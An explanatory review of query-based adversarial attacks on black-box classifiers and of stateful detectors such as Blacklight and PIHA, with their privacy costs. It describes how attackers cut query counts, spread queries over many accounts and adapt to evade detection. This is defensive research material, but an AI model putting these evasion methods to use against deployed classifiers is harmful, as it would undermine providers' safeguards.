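# Defending Black-Box Classifiers Against Query-Based Attacks, and What the Defences Cost in Privacy

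## What is a black-box classifier, and how can it be attacked through queries alone?

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "dog", or a file "malware" or "harmless". Many companies offer classifiers as online services. A customer sends an input, and the company's servers run the model and return an answer. The customer never sees the model's parameters or training data, so engineers call the model a black-box classifier. Commercial image-labelling services and licence-plate readers work this way.

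Keeping a model's parameters secret does not stop people from fooling it. By sending enough queries and studying the answers, an attacker can work out how to alter an input so that the classifier gets it wrong, even though the change is too slight for a person to notice. Providers can check customers' past queries for signs of an attack, distort the answers to mislead the attacker, or clean inputs before classifying them. Some of these defences require the provider to keep or inspect material that other people would rather keep private, so the provider has to weigh their benefit against the loss of privacy.

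### Labels, adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A classifier can return a soft label, which gives a score for every class (say cat 0.70, dog 0.25, fox 0.05), or a hard label, which names only the chosen class ("cat"). *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) uses F(x) for the list of scores that an input x receives and f(x) for the class with the highest score. Real services sometimes return something in between. Google's Cloud Vision service, attacked in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), returned scores for only some of the top classes, and those scores did not add up to one.

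Take an image x whose true class is y. An altered image x′ is an adversarial example when

f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ budget.

The first condition means that the classifier gets x′ wrong. The second means that x′ stays close to x, and the perturbation budget is the largest distance allowed between them. Most of the papers discussed here measure distance by the largest change to any single value in the image (the ℓ∞ norm). Others use Euclidean distance (the ℓ2 norm), which permits bigger changes in a few places if the rest of the image barely changes.

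A colour image of 32×32 pixels holds 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each between 0 and 1. A common budget for such images is 8/255, about 0.031, so each value may shift by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. For larger photographs, many papers allow 0.05. These limits are conventional stand-ins for a change that a person would not notice.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must make it output one particular wrong class. Targeted attacks are considerably harder, and query counts for the two are not comparable.

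### Three families of attack

An attacker who has the model's parameters can directly calculate the gradient, which gives how fast the score changes as each value in the image changes. The attacker can then push every value in the harmful direction. Attackers without the parameters have three other options. Score-based attacks use soft labels, either to estimate the gradient or to search for an adversarial example without it. Decision-based attacks use only hard labels. Transfer attacks build the adversarial example on another model and then try it on the target.

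Transfer works because different models trained for similar tasks tend to make similar mistakes. The other model may be one the attacker already has, or a surrogate trained on the target's own answers, which is a form of model extraction (copying a model by querying it). But transfer is unreliable. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on the commercial service Clarifai in which only 18% of targeted examples transferred. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) add in *Blacklight* that training the target on adversarial examples made with other models is an effective defence. However, a transfer attack with a ready-made model may send the target only one query, which leaves the provider with no search to detect.

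### One step of a score-based attack

Suppose a classifier gives a 32×32 picture of a cat the scores cat 0.7000 and dog 0.2500. The attacker tracks the gap between the two highest scores, here 0.4500, and the label changes once the cat's score falls below the dog's. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) describes this gap as a widely used target for score-based attacks.

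The attacker picks one of the 3,072 values and raises it by 0.01. The scores come back as cat 0.6999 and dog 0.2501, a gap of 0.4498. Lowering the same value by 0.01 instead gives cat 0.7001 and dog 0.2499, a gap of 0.4502. The slope is the difference between the two gaps divided by the distance between the two test points:

(0.4498 − 0.4502) / 0.02 = −0.02.

Raising this value therefore helps the attacker, though hardly at all: spending the full budget of 0.031 on it would narrow the gap by about 0.0006. But there are 3,072 values and their effects add up. If the slopes averaged only 0.005 in size, moving every value by the full budget in its own harmful direction would narrow the gap by roughly 3,072 × 0.005 × 0.031 ≈ 0.48, which is more than the whole gap. (This treats the classifier as a straight line near the image. It isn't quite, so real attacks take several smaller steps and measure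 again after each.)

Measuring a slope from both sides this way is called the method of central differences, and it takes two queries per value. One full gradient for the small cat picture therefore needs 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 queries, all before the attacker's first step. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) calculated in *ZOO* that a single gradient for a larger, 299×299 photograph would take 536,406 queries, and that a targeted attack might need hundreds of steps. Their attack avoided this by updating a few values at a time, starting with those likely to matter most.

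A cheaper method changes all the values at once. The attacker draws a random direction u, a list of 3,072 random numbers, adds a small multiple μ of it to the image, and reads the new gap. If the gap has narrowed, u points partly the right way; if it has widened, the opposite of u does. After m such trials the attacker averages the directions, each weighted by the change it produced:

gradient ≈ (1/m) × Σ [L(x + μuᵢ) − L(x)] / μ × uᵢ,

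where L is the gap. This costs m + 1 queries whatever the size of the image. With 50 directions the bill is 51 queries instead of 6,144.

Using only a few random directions makes the gradient estimate less accurate. In 3,072 dimensions, an estimate from 50 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with the true gradient, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. That is usually good enough, because the attacker needs a direction that leads downhill, not necessarily the steepest one. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that getting the sign right for the largest 20 to 30% of slopes is enough for success rates above 70%.

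Ilyas and colleagues built their attack on this idea, using a technique called natural evolution strategies (NES). They sampled 50 points for each estimate, moved the image by a fixed amount according to the sign of each estimated slope, and clipped the result to keep it within the budget. Hayes (2018), in *A note on hyperparameters in black-box adversarial examples*, found that the kind of random numbers made almost no difference, but that the size of the test step greatly affected the version that measures from one side only. That version succeeded on about 10% of images with a step of 0.01. With a step of 0.0001, it succeeded on nearly all of them and needed fewer queries than any two-sided version.

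Other score-based attacks use random search instead of estimating slopes. They try a change and keep it only if the score moves the right way. SimBA takes one direction at a time from a fixed set, adds it to the image, and tries subtracting it if adding it did not help. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that first covers the image with thin vertical stripes at the limit of the perturbation budget. It then recolours square patches at random positions, again using nearly the whole budget, and shrinks the squares as the search continues. Each trial uses one query. For attacks with a fixed budget in the ℓ∞ norm, the survey *SoK* (2023) rates such gradient-free methods above gradient estimation.

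The number of queries an attack needs also depends on which class scores it tracks. Some attacks track only the score of the true class, and *Opportunistic Target Selection* (Tariolle and Yger, 2026) showed that these waste queries by drifting from one wrong class towards another. Its method ran SimBA briefly, then fixed the target as whichever wrong class had the highest score at that point. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, this raised SimBA's success rate within 10,000 iterations from 43% to 70%.

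### When only the label comes back

When a classifier returns only a hard label, the attacker can't see how small changes to the image affect the classifier's scores. Changing a pixel value by 0.01, like almost any other small change, leaves the label as "cat". Decision-based attacks therefore usually start from an image that the classifier already labels differently, such as random noise or a photograph of something else, and move it towards the original.

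The label changes somewhere on the straight line between the two images. The attacker can find that point by binary search, querying the midpoint, keeping the half in which the label changes, and repeating. Ten queries locate the border to within about a thousandth of the line's length. The Boundary Attack then takes small random steps along the border and keeps those that bring the image closer to the original while the label stays wrong. HopSkipJump chooses its steps more systematically. It tries many small random changes to an image at the border, where the label alone shows which side each change lands on. It averages these changes, counting each as plus or minus according to its label, to estimate the direction that leads away from the border. It then takes a step in that direction and repeats the binary search.

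More recent attacks use the fact that successful ℓ∞ perturbations tend to change nearly every pixel value by the maximum the budget allows, so the attack only has to choose the sign of each change, up or down. RayS flips these signs for half the image at once, then for quarters, then eighths, and keeps a flip whenever it shortens the distance to the decision boundary. Liu and colleagues refined this approach in DPAttack, which derives its first guess from patterns in the image without using any queries.

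### How many queries it takes

In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries for a targeted attack using full scores (soft labels) on a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With only the labels (hard labels), they needed 2.7 million. Counts in this year's papers are far lower. *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) compares three score-based attacks, including its own, RIBA, which trains a tiny network on the attacker's computer to predict the target's scores and makes 160 training updates per query. Liu and colleagues ran a similar comparison for hard labels. All the attacks in the table are untargeted.

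| Attack | Label | Images, classifier and budget | Success | Mean queries | Median queries | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | soft | CIFAR-10 (32×32), ResNet-18, 8/255 | 99.8% | 233 | 116 | Krone and colleagues |
| Square Attack | soft | same | 100% | 147 | 67 | Krone and colleagues |
| RIBA | soft | same | 100% | 107 | 50 | Krone and colleagues |
| SimBA | soft | ImageNet, Inception-v3, 0.05 | 84.8% | 1,567 | 1,021 | Krone and colleagues |
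| Square Attack | soft | same | 99.6% | 221 | 31 | Krone and colleagues |
| RIBA | soft | same | 99.2% | 239 | 66 | Krone and colleagues |
| HopSkipJump | hard | ImageNet, ResNet-50, 0.05 | 21% | 210 | 149 | Liu and colleagues |
| RayS | hard | same | 100% | 522 | 263 | Liu and colleagues |
| DPAttack | hard | same | 100% | 180 | 39 | Liu and colleagues |

These means and medians cover only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on difficult images looks more efficient than it is. HopSkipJump's median of 149 queries is lower than RayS's 263, but it failed on four images out of five within the limit of 5,000 queries. Query counts also depend on the target model and the perturbation budget. Square Attack needed a median of 31 queries against Inception-v3 with a budget of 0.05, while Tariolle and Yger measured 366 for it against ResNet-50 with the tighter budget of 8/255.

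Even so, the trend toward fewer queries is clear enough. Hiding the scores once multiplied the number of queries an attacker needed by more than 200, but on ImageNet the best median query count for hard-label attacks is now in the same range as those for soft-label attacks. A version of DPAttack also worked on four commercial labelling services, from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, succeeding on 75% to 100% of images with about 20 queries on average. *Latent Danger Zone* (2025) reports 2.19 queries per image against a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With so few queries, the attack can do little searching, so the adversarial example must be almost finished before the first query.

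A more robust classifier still slows these attacks. Against a network trained on adversarial examples, RIBA succeeded on only 18% of CIFAR-10 images and needed 1,117 queries on average. A strong attack with full access to the parameters also succeeded on 18%, so keeping that network's parameters secret added little protection beyond what the training provided.

Money is no longer much of an obstacle either. In 2018 Clarifai charged about $2.40 per thousand queries after the first 2,500, so a million-query attack cost about $2,400. At the same rate, a 200-query attack costs about 50 cents, or nothing if it fits in the free allowance. Some queries can still be risky, though. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) gives the example of content moderation, where an image classified as forbidden may trigger a review or a penalty, and presents attacks designed to make fewer of those queries.

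### What the provider knows, and when

A provider defends its classifier online, meaning that it must answer each query as it arrives, without knowing the true label. An investigator with a complete log could start from a finished adversarial example and trace the queries that led to it, but the provider has to judge each query before the attack is finished, while honest customers wait for answers. The provider also can't check whether its classifier has just made a mistake, because customers send images to find out what is in them, whereas the attacker chose the original picture and knows its correct label.

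Li and colleagues make assumptions about the attacker and defender that many later papers share. The attacker cannot see the model's parameters but can send millions of queries and has ample computing power. The defender sees every query and can store data on past ones, but has limited storage and clears the record every day or two. Li and colleagues begin with an attacker who is unaware of the defence, then consider adaptive attackers, who know or infer how it works and adjust their attacks. Feng and colleagues assume an attacker who knows less, starting without knowing whether any defence is present and learning about it from rejected queries.

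Both papers also assume that the attacker can open many accounts that appear to belong to different people, which security researchers call Sybil accounts. These undermine any defence that examines customers one at a time. If an attacker spreads 200 queries evenly over 100 accounts, each account makes only two, too few to look like a search. Banning an account achieves little, because the attacker keeps what they have learned and continues from another account. Feng and colleagues conclude that Sybil accounts trivially break a defence that keeps a separate query store (the record of earlier queries) for each account and responds by banning. The obvious remedy is to keep one store for all customers, but this raises a privacy question for everyone who uses the service.

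### Whose privacy is at stake

The people who send queries have the most direct interest in privacy, because their images may show faces, homes or medical scans. They need protection from the provider and its staff, from anyone who breaks into the query store or obtains it by legal order, and possibly from other customers, if how the service responds reveals what the store contains. Honest customers gain nothing personally from having their queries kept, but a store that covers all accounts has to include them because the provider does not know in advance which queries belong to an attack.

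The people whose data trained the model may never have used the service. They need protection from anyone who can query the classifier, because its answers can help reveal whether a person's record was in the training data (membership inference). The model's owner wants to keep the model's parameters and behaviour from customers who might copy them, and from any outside firm it hires to run a defence.

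A defence that serves one of these interests may not serve the others. Returning only hard labels gives outsiders less information for probing the training data or copying the model, and Liu and colleagues mention privacy regulation as one reason why some deployed systems already withhold scores. But it does not protect the people who send queries, because the provider still receives their images. Encrypting queries so that the provider cannot read them would protect those people, but it would also prevent a detector from comparing the queries. Papers call all these kinds of defence "privacy-preserving", so the term means little unless it is clear whose privacy is protected and from whom.

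## How can a provider detect an attack from the history of queries?

A provider can keep a record of earlier queries and treat near-copies as a sign that someone is searching for an adversarial example. Security researchers call this stateful detection. An attacker has to send a run of queries that barely differ, which honest customers seldom do. The attacker in the worked example above sent the same cat picture thousands of times, each time with one value moved by 0.01. Li and colleagues ran eight attacks on an ImageNet classifier and found that the average distance between consecutive queries was 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two photographs picked at random.

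The attacker sends near-copies because the search requires testing points close to the current image and moving in small steps. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) made this argument in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* and built what they believed was the first detector based on it. Attempts to detect tampering from a single image had mostly failed, and they thought a history of queries would give the defender a better chance.

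### The parts of a stateful detector

Feng and colleagues describe detectors of this kind as four parts placed around the classifier. A feature extractor turns each incoming query into a compact description. A query store holds the descriptions of earlier queries, up to some limit. A similarity procedure scores the new description against the stored ones, and an action function determines the response. The classifier answers as usual unless there is a close match, in which case the provider may refuse to answer or close the account. Either way, the new description goes into the store.

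Detectors differ mainly in which queries they treat as similar and which users' queries they store together. Both choices affect users, because the provider and anyone who breaks into its systems can access the record of what they sent.

### A separate store for each account

The simplest way to compare two images is to subtract their pixel values. Chen, Carlini and Wagner rejected this method because a slight rotation or shift changes most of the pixel values while leaving the picture looking the same, so an attacker could easily evade detection. They also objected that the provider would have to keep a full copy of every image, which would put privacy at risk and take up storage.

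Instead they trained a small neural network, the encoder, to turn each image into a list of 256 numbers called an embedding. Similar-looking images should get embeddings that are close together. The training minimises

‖E(a) − E(a′)‖² + max(0, m² − ‖E(b) − E(c)‖²),

where E(a) is the embedding of image a, a′ is a copy of a that someone has slightly rotated, shifted, brightened or otherwise altered, and b and c are two different images. The first term pulls the embeddings of a and its copy together. The other pushes b and c apart until the distance between them reaches m (about 3.2 in their tests), after which it has no further effect.

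For each new query, the detector finds the 50 nearest embeddings among that account's earlier queries and averages the 50 distances. If the average falls below a threshold, it flags the query. Averaging over more neighbours permits a higher threshold at the same false positive rate, but this gain levels off at about 50. Using more neighbours also delays detection, since the detector can't flag anything until the account has sent that many queries.

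Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that streaming the whole CIFAR-10 training set through the detector would flag 0.1% of the images. They noted that some earlier detectors had accepted a rate of about 5%. Even at 0.1%, an honest customer who sent all 50,000 training images would trigger about 50 flags, and in this scheme one flag is enough for a ban. They acknowledged that a real service might need a lower rate.

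Two targeted hard-label attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.05 succeeded every time against the detector, but the attacker had to open a new account after each detection. The label-only version of NES needed 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and set off 288. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, the highest rate possible for a detector that needs 50 earlier queries.

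How much protection this gives depends on how hard it is to open an account. Chen and colleagues assumed that each account requires something of real value, such as a valid credit card or phone number, so they measured the strength of their defence by the number of accounts an attacker would use up.

They also calculated how much time or money an attacker would need to avoid detection with a single account. The attack they found most effective, which disguised its queries, still set off 97 detections. If the provider stores each query for 100 hours, an attacker who waits for the stored queries to expire before each detection would need 9,700 hours, or more than a year. If the provider keeps the latest 10,000 queries, the attacker can send 10,000 irrelevant queries before each detection to replace the stored ones. At Google's price then of $1.50 per thousand queries, that would cost about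 $1,500 for one adversarial example, against about $20 with no detector. For the provider, storing 100 hours of queries from a customer sending them non-stop at Google's limit of 1,800 a minute would take 5.5 GB, which cost at most 14 cents a month.

### Why several accounts defeat it

Li and colleagues tested this detector against attackers who moved to a new account after each ban. One attack took 328 queries. The detector caught six of them and the classifier answered the other 322, which was enough for the attack to succeed. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the detector caught 1.0% to 2.1% of the queries, and none of the attacks became less successful. PRADA, a detector designed to catch people copying a model, did no better, taking more than 110 queries to flag each account.

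An attacker who first finds out roughly how many queries lead to a ban can avoid losing any accounts. If a detector needs 50 earlier queries for a comparison, the attacker can send 50 from each account without risking a ban, so seven accounts are enough for a 328-query attack.

Attacks have since become short enough that one account may do. DPAttack, the 2026 hard-label attack described above, needed a median of 39 queries on ImageNet. About half of its successful attacks would therefore end before this detector could make its first comparison. (DPAttack's figure is for untargeted attacks, which are easier than the targeted ones in the earlier tests.)

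The 2019 design was too slow to run on one store shared by all customers. It compares each new query with every stored one, so the delay grows with the number of stored queries. With a million stored CIFAR-10 queries, Li and colleagues measured 12 seconds per query, while the classifier took 50 milliseconds. Checking one 224×224 photograph against a million others by comparing raw pixels took 23 minutes.

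### Blacklight, step by step

Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to make a shared store practical. It reduces each image to a short fingerprint that it can look up almost instantly.

1. Blacklight adds a secret random number, called a salt, to every value in the image, using a different one for each position. It wraps the sums around at 255 and sorts them into bands 50 steps wide. Most tiny changes leave a value in the same band.
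2. It lays the rows of pixels end to end as one long list and slides a window of 20 values along the list, one place at a time.
3. It applies a hash function, SHA-3, to each window together with another secret salt. The same window always gives the same hash, while a window with even one value in a different band gives an unrelated hash. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from a hash to the window.
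4. It sorts the hashes numerically and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.
5. If the new fingerprint shares more than 25 hashes with any stored fingerprint, it flags the query.

The classifier still receives the original image, so the rounding does not affect its accuracy.

Suppose one position has a salt of 30 and a pixel value of 100. The sum is 130, which falls in the band from 100 to 149. Raising the pixel to 103 gives 133, which is in the same band, so Blacklight registers no change. Raising it to 120 gives 150, which is in the next band. Without the salt, an attacker could work out where the bands begin and nudge values across the edges.

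A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a window of 20 fits in 3,072 − 20 + 1 = 3,053 positions. If an attacker moves one value into another band, at most 20 windows contain it, and at least 3,033 hashes stay the same. Because hashes look random, the top 50 amount to a random sample of the windows, but one that comes out the same whenever the image is the same. The expected number of fingerprint hashes that change is therefore at most

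50 × 20 / 3,053 ≈ 0.33.

The old and new fingerprints will usually share 49 or 50 hashes, far more than the 25 needed for a flag.

Most attacks change every value, but by a smaller amount. At the default setting that Chen and colleagues list for NES, a test query shifts a typical value by about a fifth of a step on the scale from 0 to 255. Fewer than 0.5% of the values then change band, about 91% of the windows are unchanged, and roughly 45 of the 50 hashes still match. If the changes are scattered at random, about 105 of the 3,072 values must change band to alter half of the windows.

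The point at which two images stop matching is quite sharp. Let N be the number of windows, D the number of window hashes that differ between two images, S the size of the fingerprint and T the threshold. Li and colleagues proved that the probability of a flag is at most

Σ C(N − D, k) × C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over k from T + 1 to S,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is the chance that 50 hashes drawn at random include more than 25 of those the images share. With the CIFAR-10 settings it is about 99% when 1,000 of the 3,053 hashes differ, and below 1% when 2,000 do. The rates they measured stayed close to this limit.

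Blacklight indexes earlier queries by their hashes. For each new query, Blacklight looks up its hashes and finds the earlier query that shares the most of them. The time this takes hardly depends on how many queries are stored.

### How Blacklight did in tests

The 2022 version of Blacklight was tested against eight targeted attacks on four datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), GTSRB (German traffic signs), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each attempt could use up to 100,000 queries. The attacks included ECO, which uses scores but does not estimate gradients, and both versions of NES. QEBA and Policy-Driven refine HopSkipJump, and SurFree is a hard-label attack that tries out directions without estimating a gradient. Each cell gives the share of attack queries that Blacklight caught, followed by the average number of queries it let through before the first detection.

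| Attack | MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, with scores | 99.5% / 2 | 98.5% / 2 | 98.3% / 2 | 99.4% / 2 |
| NES, labels only | 99.0% / 2 | 98.0% / 3 | 98.7% / 2 | 98.2% / 2 |
| ECO | 99.9% / 2 | 100.0% / 2 | 99.4% / 2 | 99.6% / 2 |
| Boundary Attack | 64.2% / 18 | 64.3% / 22 | 64.4% / 25 | 95.1% / 42 |
| HopSkipJump | 98.1% / 6 | 98.2% / 5 | 97.1% / 7 | 98.7% / 7 |
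| QEBA | 98.4% / 8 | 99.5% / 8 | 96.9% / 6 | 98.3% / 6 |
| SurFree | 97.9% / 7 | 98.3% / 8 | 96.8% / 8 | 97.6% / 7 |
| Policy-Driven | 99.0% / 8 | 98.1% / 5 | 97.3% / 7 | 99.1% / 8 |

Blacklight detected every attack at some point. When it also refused to answer the flagged queries, no attack succeeded on any dataset. Without Blacklight, HopSkipJump and the three newest attacks succeeded on at least 99% of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. The result means much less for others, such as label-only NES on MNIST, which succeeded on only 1% of images even without the defence.

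Blacklight was least effective at detecting queries from the Boundary Attack. It missed more than a third of them on three of the datasets, and in an earlier version of the paper, with fewer test images, it detected only 61.6% of them on MNIST. The attack starts from a different image and moves slowly towards the one being attacked, so Blacklight detects it at a later stage than the other attacks. Even when Li and colleagues let it continue for a million queries, it never succeeded against Blacklight.

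These attacks were long by current standards, mostly taking from about a thousand to tens of thousands of queries, so Blacklight had many chances to find a match. To imitate shorter attacks, Li and colleagues picked out evenly spaced queries from the recorded attacks on CIFAR-10. With 50 queries kept from each attack, Blacklight still detected 89% of Boundary Attacks and all attacks of the other four kinds. With 10 kept, it detected at least 91% of HopSkipJump, ECO and score-based NES attacks, but only 48% of Boundary Attacks and 31% of label-only NES attacks. These results are at best a rough guide to how Blacklight would handle attacks designed to finish in 10 queries, which would choose their queries differently and might place them closer together or further apart.

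Blacklight also worked on text. Li and colleagues replaced pixels with the lists of numbers that language models use to represent words, and ran three attacks on a classifier of film reviews. Blacklight caught more than 99.7% of the attack queries, with a false positive rate of 0.49%.

A fingerprint takes 1.6 KB, so a million of them fit in about 2 GB. On an ordinary desktop processor, checking a CIFAR-10 image against a million earlier ones took 4 to 8 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent computing hashes. A version for graphics processors took 0.4 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 image and 20 milliseconds for an ImageNet photograph.

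### Harmless queries that look like an attack

Honest customers sometimes send near-copies too. Li and colleagues sent Blacklight a million ImageNet photographs without clearing the store, and it wrongly flagged 0.37% of them. They then downloaded 80,000 photographs from Flickr for each of 20 search words, to test whether pictures of the same kind of thing would be wrongly flagged more often. The average rate was again 0.37%, ranging from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". The rate was 1.74% for still frames from YouTube videos of celebrities.

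The Flickr and video tests excluded images that were identical down to the last pixel, about 1,000 for each Flickr search word and 33,227 of the 587,137 video frames. Blacklight would have flagged these too, which by a simple count raises the rates to about 1.7% for Flickr and 7.3% for video. A provider could handle exact duplicates by returning the earlier answer, since an attacker gains nothing from repeating a query. Near-duplicates are harder to handle, and a fixed camera watching an empty corridor would probably produce far more of them than videos of moving faces.

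Even a low false positive rate produces many wrongful flags on a large service. Li and colleagues mention that Facebook's moderation systems handled about 300 million images a day. At a rate of 0.37%, that would mean 1.1 million wrongful flags every day. The rate could be higher at that scale, because their largest test had only a million images in the store, and a fuller store offers more chances for an accidental match. The provider can demand a closer match before flagging, but then more attack queries get through. Requiring only 15 shared hashes instead of 25 raised the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 from almost nothing to 0.74%.

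### PIHA and other designs

*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) also uses one store for all accounts, but its fingerprint is a perceptual hash. This short code changes little when a picture changes little, unlike SHA-3's output, which changes completely. PIHA first blurs away fine detail with a low-pass filter and converts the image to a format that separates brightness from colour. It then divides the image into blocks and describes each one by its local binary patterns, which record whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours. Brightening the whole picture evenly leaves those comparisons mostly unchanged, so it should not hide a near-copy from PIHA.

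That tolerance can also produce false positives. Li and colleagues considered ordinary perceptual hashes for Blacklight but rejected them. One of them, dhash, wrongly flagged more than 10% of the Flickr photographs and 67% of the video frames. PIHA uses a different hash, so those rates may not apply, but any hash that overlooks larger changes will make it harder to separate attacks from ordinary similar pictures.

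Feng and colleagues compare these three detectors with IIoT-SDA, which protects malware classifiers in industrial equipment. IIoT-SDA arranges a program's bytes in a grid and computes an embedding from the grid.

| Detector | Store | What it compares | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | one per account | embeddings, 50 nearest | ban the account |
| IIoT-SDA | one per account | embeddings, 11 nearest | refuse the query |
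| Blacklight | shared by all accounts | salted hashes, nearest one | refuse the query |
| PIHA | shared by all accounts | perceptual hashes, nearest one | refuse the query |

Later work has looked for other signs of a search. *Mind the Gap* (2025) analyses how queries change from one to the next.

### Ban, refuse or mislead

Banning an account as soon as the detector flags a query is a harsh penalty for an honest customer who happened to send similar pictures, but does little to stop an attacker with many accounts. It also lets an attacker test whether the encoder treats a set of images as similar, by sending 51 of them from a new account and seeing whether it is banned. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest delaying the ban until the account's number of queries reaches the next in a series of fixed values, each 10% higher than the last. The attacker then learns less about which query caused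 the ban, but can make up to 10% more queries before it takes effect.

Li and colleagues chose to refuse each flagged query and leave the account open. An honest customer loses one answer rather than the account, and the provider doesn't need to know which accounts belong to the same person. But this works only if the detector catches nearly every attack query. The 2019 detector caught at most about 2% of them, so it could not have relied on refusals. With a shared store, the service may also refuse a customer because a stranger sent nearly the same picture earlier, which reveals something about the store's contents. Attackers also learn from a refusal that their query was too similar to an earlier one, and Feng and colleagues later used this to get past all four detectors in the table.

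A provider could instead hide that it has detected an attack by returning a misleading answer. Li and colleagues noted that making up convincing false answers takes extra computation and record-keeping, and that the provider must avoid accidentally returning a correct one. False positives would also do more harm, because a customer who gets a false label may act on it, whereas one who gets a refusal knows that something went wrong and can try again or complain.

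### Clearing the store every day

At 300 million images a day, Blacklight's fingerprints would take up about 480 GB daily, so no provider can keep them all for ever. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the provider empties the store every day or two and changes the secret salt for the hashes at the same time. With a new salt, the same image produces entirely different hashes, so the provider could not compare new queries with old fingerprints even if it had kept them.

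A patient attacker can stop at each refusal and continue after the next reset. Li and colleagues simulated such attacks on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump was the fastest, needing 1,121 queries over 1,092 resets, or about three years if the provider clears the store once a day. The Boundary Attack needed 2,285 resets, and label-only NES needed 65,837.

HopSkipJump thus advanced by about one query per reset. At that pace, an attack that needs only 39 queries would take less than six weeks, so the three-year estimate depends heavily on how many queries attacks needed in 2022. It also depends on how often the provider clears the store. Hourly resets would leave much less customer history for an intruder to find, but they would cut HopSkipJump's time from three years to about 45 days.

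## How well does query-history detection hold up against attackers who adapt?

The detection rates above mostly come from attacks that ignore the detector. An adaptive attacker can make each query less like the last. The provider can respond by treating looser matches as signs of an attack, but more harmless pictures will then match too. Stateful detection stops such an attacker only if queries that differ enough to escape detection no longer help the attack.

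### Why catching wider spacing means more false positives

Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, put this trade-off into mathematical form. They write H(x) for the description that the detector computes from an image x, and τ for the greatest distance at which two descriptions count as a match. The two rates are

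detection rate = P(‖H(x) − H(x + δ)‖ ≤ τ)

false positive rate = P(‖H(a) − H(b)‖ ≤ τ),

where δ is the random change that the attacker adds to x, and a and b are two unrelated harmless images. Raising τ to catch bigger changes can therefore only raise the false positive rate or leave it the same.

This false positive rate is for a single pair of images, but a working detector compares each new query with every stored query. If one pair in a billion matches by accident, a harmless query checked against a million stored queries has about a 0.1% chance of a false match.

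To get a general bound, Hooda and colleagues assume that H roughly preserves distances. The distance between two descriptions is at least K_L times and at most K_U times the distance between the images. Let M be the average distance between two harmless images, and FP the false positive rate. If few harmless pairs match, τ can't be very large: Markov's inequality gives τ ≤ K_U × M / (1 − FP). The detector also can't match any change longer than τ/K_L. Together these give

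detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ (K_U/K_L) × M / (1 − FP)).

Wider spacing increases δ and lowers this ceiling, while accepting more false positives raises it. But the ceiling is very loose. K_U/K_L is at least 1, so the limit on δ is never smaller than M, the distance between two unrelated photographs. Blacklight reports that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than M. For such small changes the ceiling is practically 100%, so the theorem shows which way the rates move but not by how much.

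Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA at different thresholds, using a million images each from ImageNet and TinyImages, the much larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. (For PIHA on ImageNet, they used 100,000 and extrapolated.) Higher detection rates always came with more false positives, and this trade-off worsened as the attacker spaced queries further apart. PIHA could detect more than Blacklight on TinyImages, but both did badly on ImageNet once the standard deviation of the attacker's changes exceeded 0.01.

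At any given false positive rate, gradients estimated from more widely spaced queries were also less effective at pushing the classifier towards a mistake. But a rough estimate is usually good enough, as the cat example showed, so the attacker can still space queries out to some extent.

### What adaptive attackers achieved

Feng and colleagues showed that this room exists in practice. They adapted six attacks to learn from the detector's refusals and ran each on 100 images, with a limit of 100,000 queries per image. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six attacks. CelebA-HQ is a collection of celebrity portraits.

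| Detector | Data | Success before adapting | Success after adapting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81–99% |
| Blacklight | ImageNet | 0% | 38–100% |
| Blacklight | CelebA-HQ | 0% | 73–100% |
| PIHA | CIFAR-10 | 0–29% | 67–99% |
| PIHA | ImageNet | 0–28% | 46–100% |
| PIHA | CelebA-HQ | 0–39% | 70–100% |
| IIoT-SDA | malware | 0–91% | 30–100% |

In every row, at least one attack reached a 99% success rate, and an attacker can choose the best method available. Some attacks remained fairly weak against Blacklight on ImageNet, where the Boundary Attack reached only 38%. Even without adaptation, SurFree succeeded 91% of the time against IIoT-SDA. Against the 2019 detector with separate stores, the attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of CIFAR-10 images, using 2 to 21 accounts on average.

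Adjusting the detectors did not help much. A stricter setting for Blacklight raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% on about a million small images, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Running Blacklight and PIHA together left success rates between 63% and 95%. The detectors made attacks take more queries, but at commercial prices the extra queries cost from less than $1 to about $18 per adversarial example.

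Blacklight was less effective for text. It cut the success rate of an ordinary word-substitution attack on film reviews from 100% to 0%, but an adapted version of the attack succeeded 78% of the time. The adapted attack changed 20% of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.

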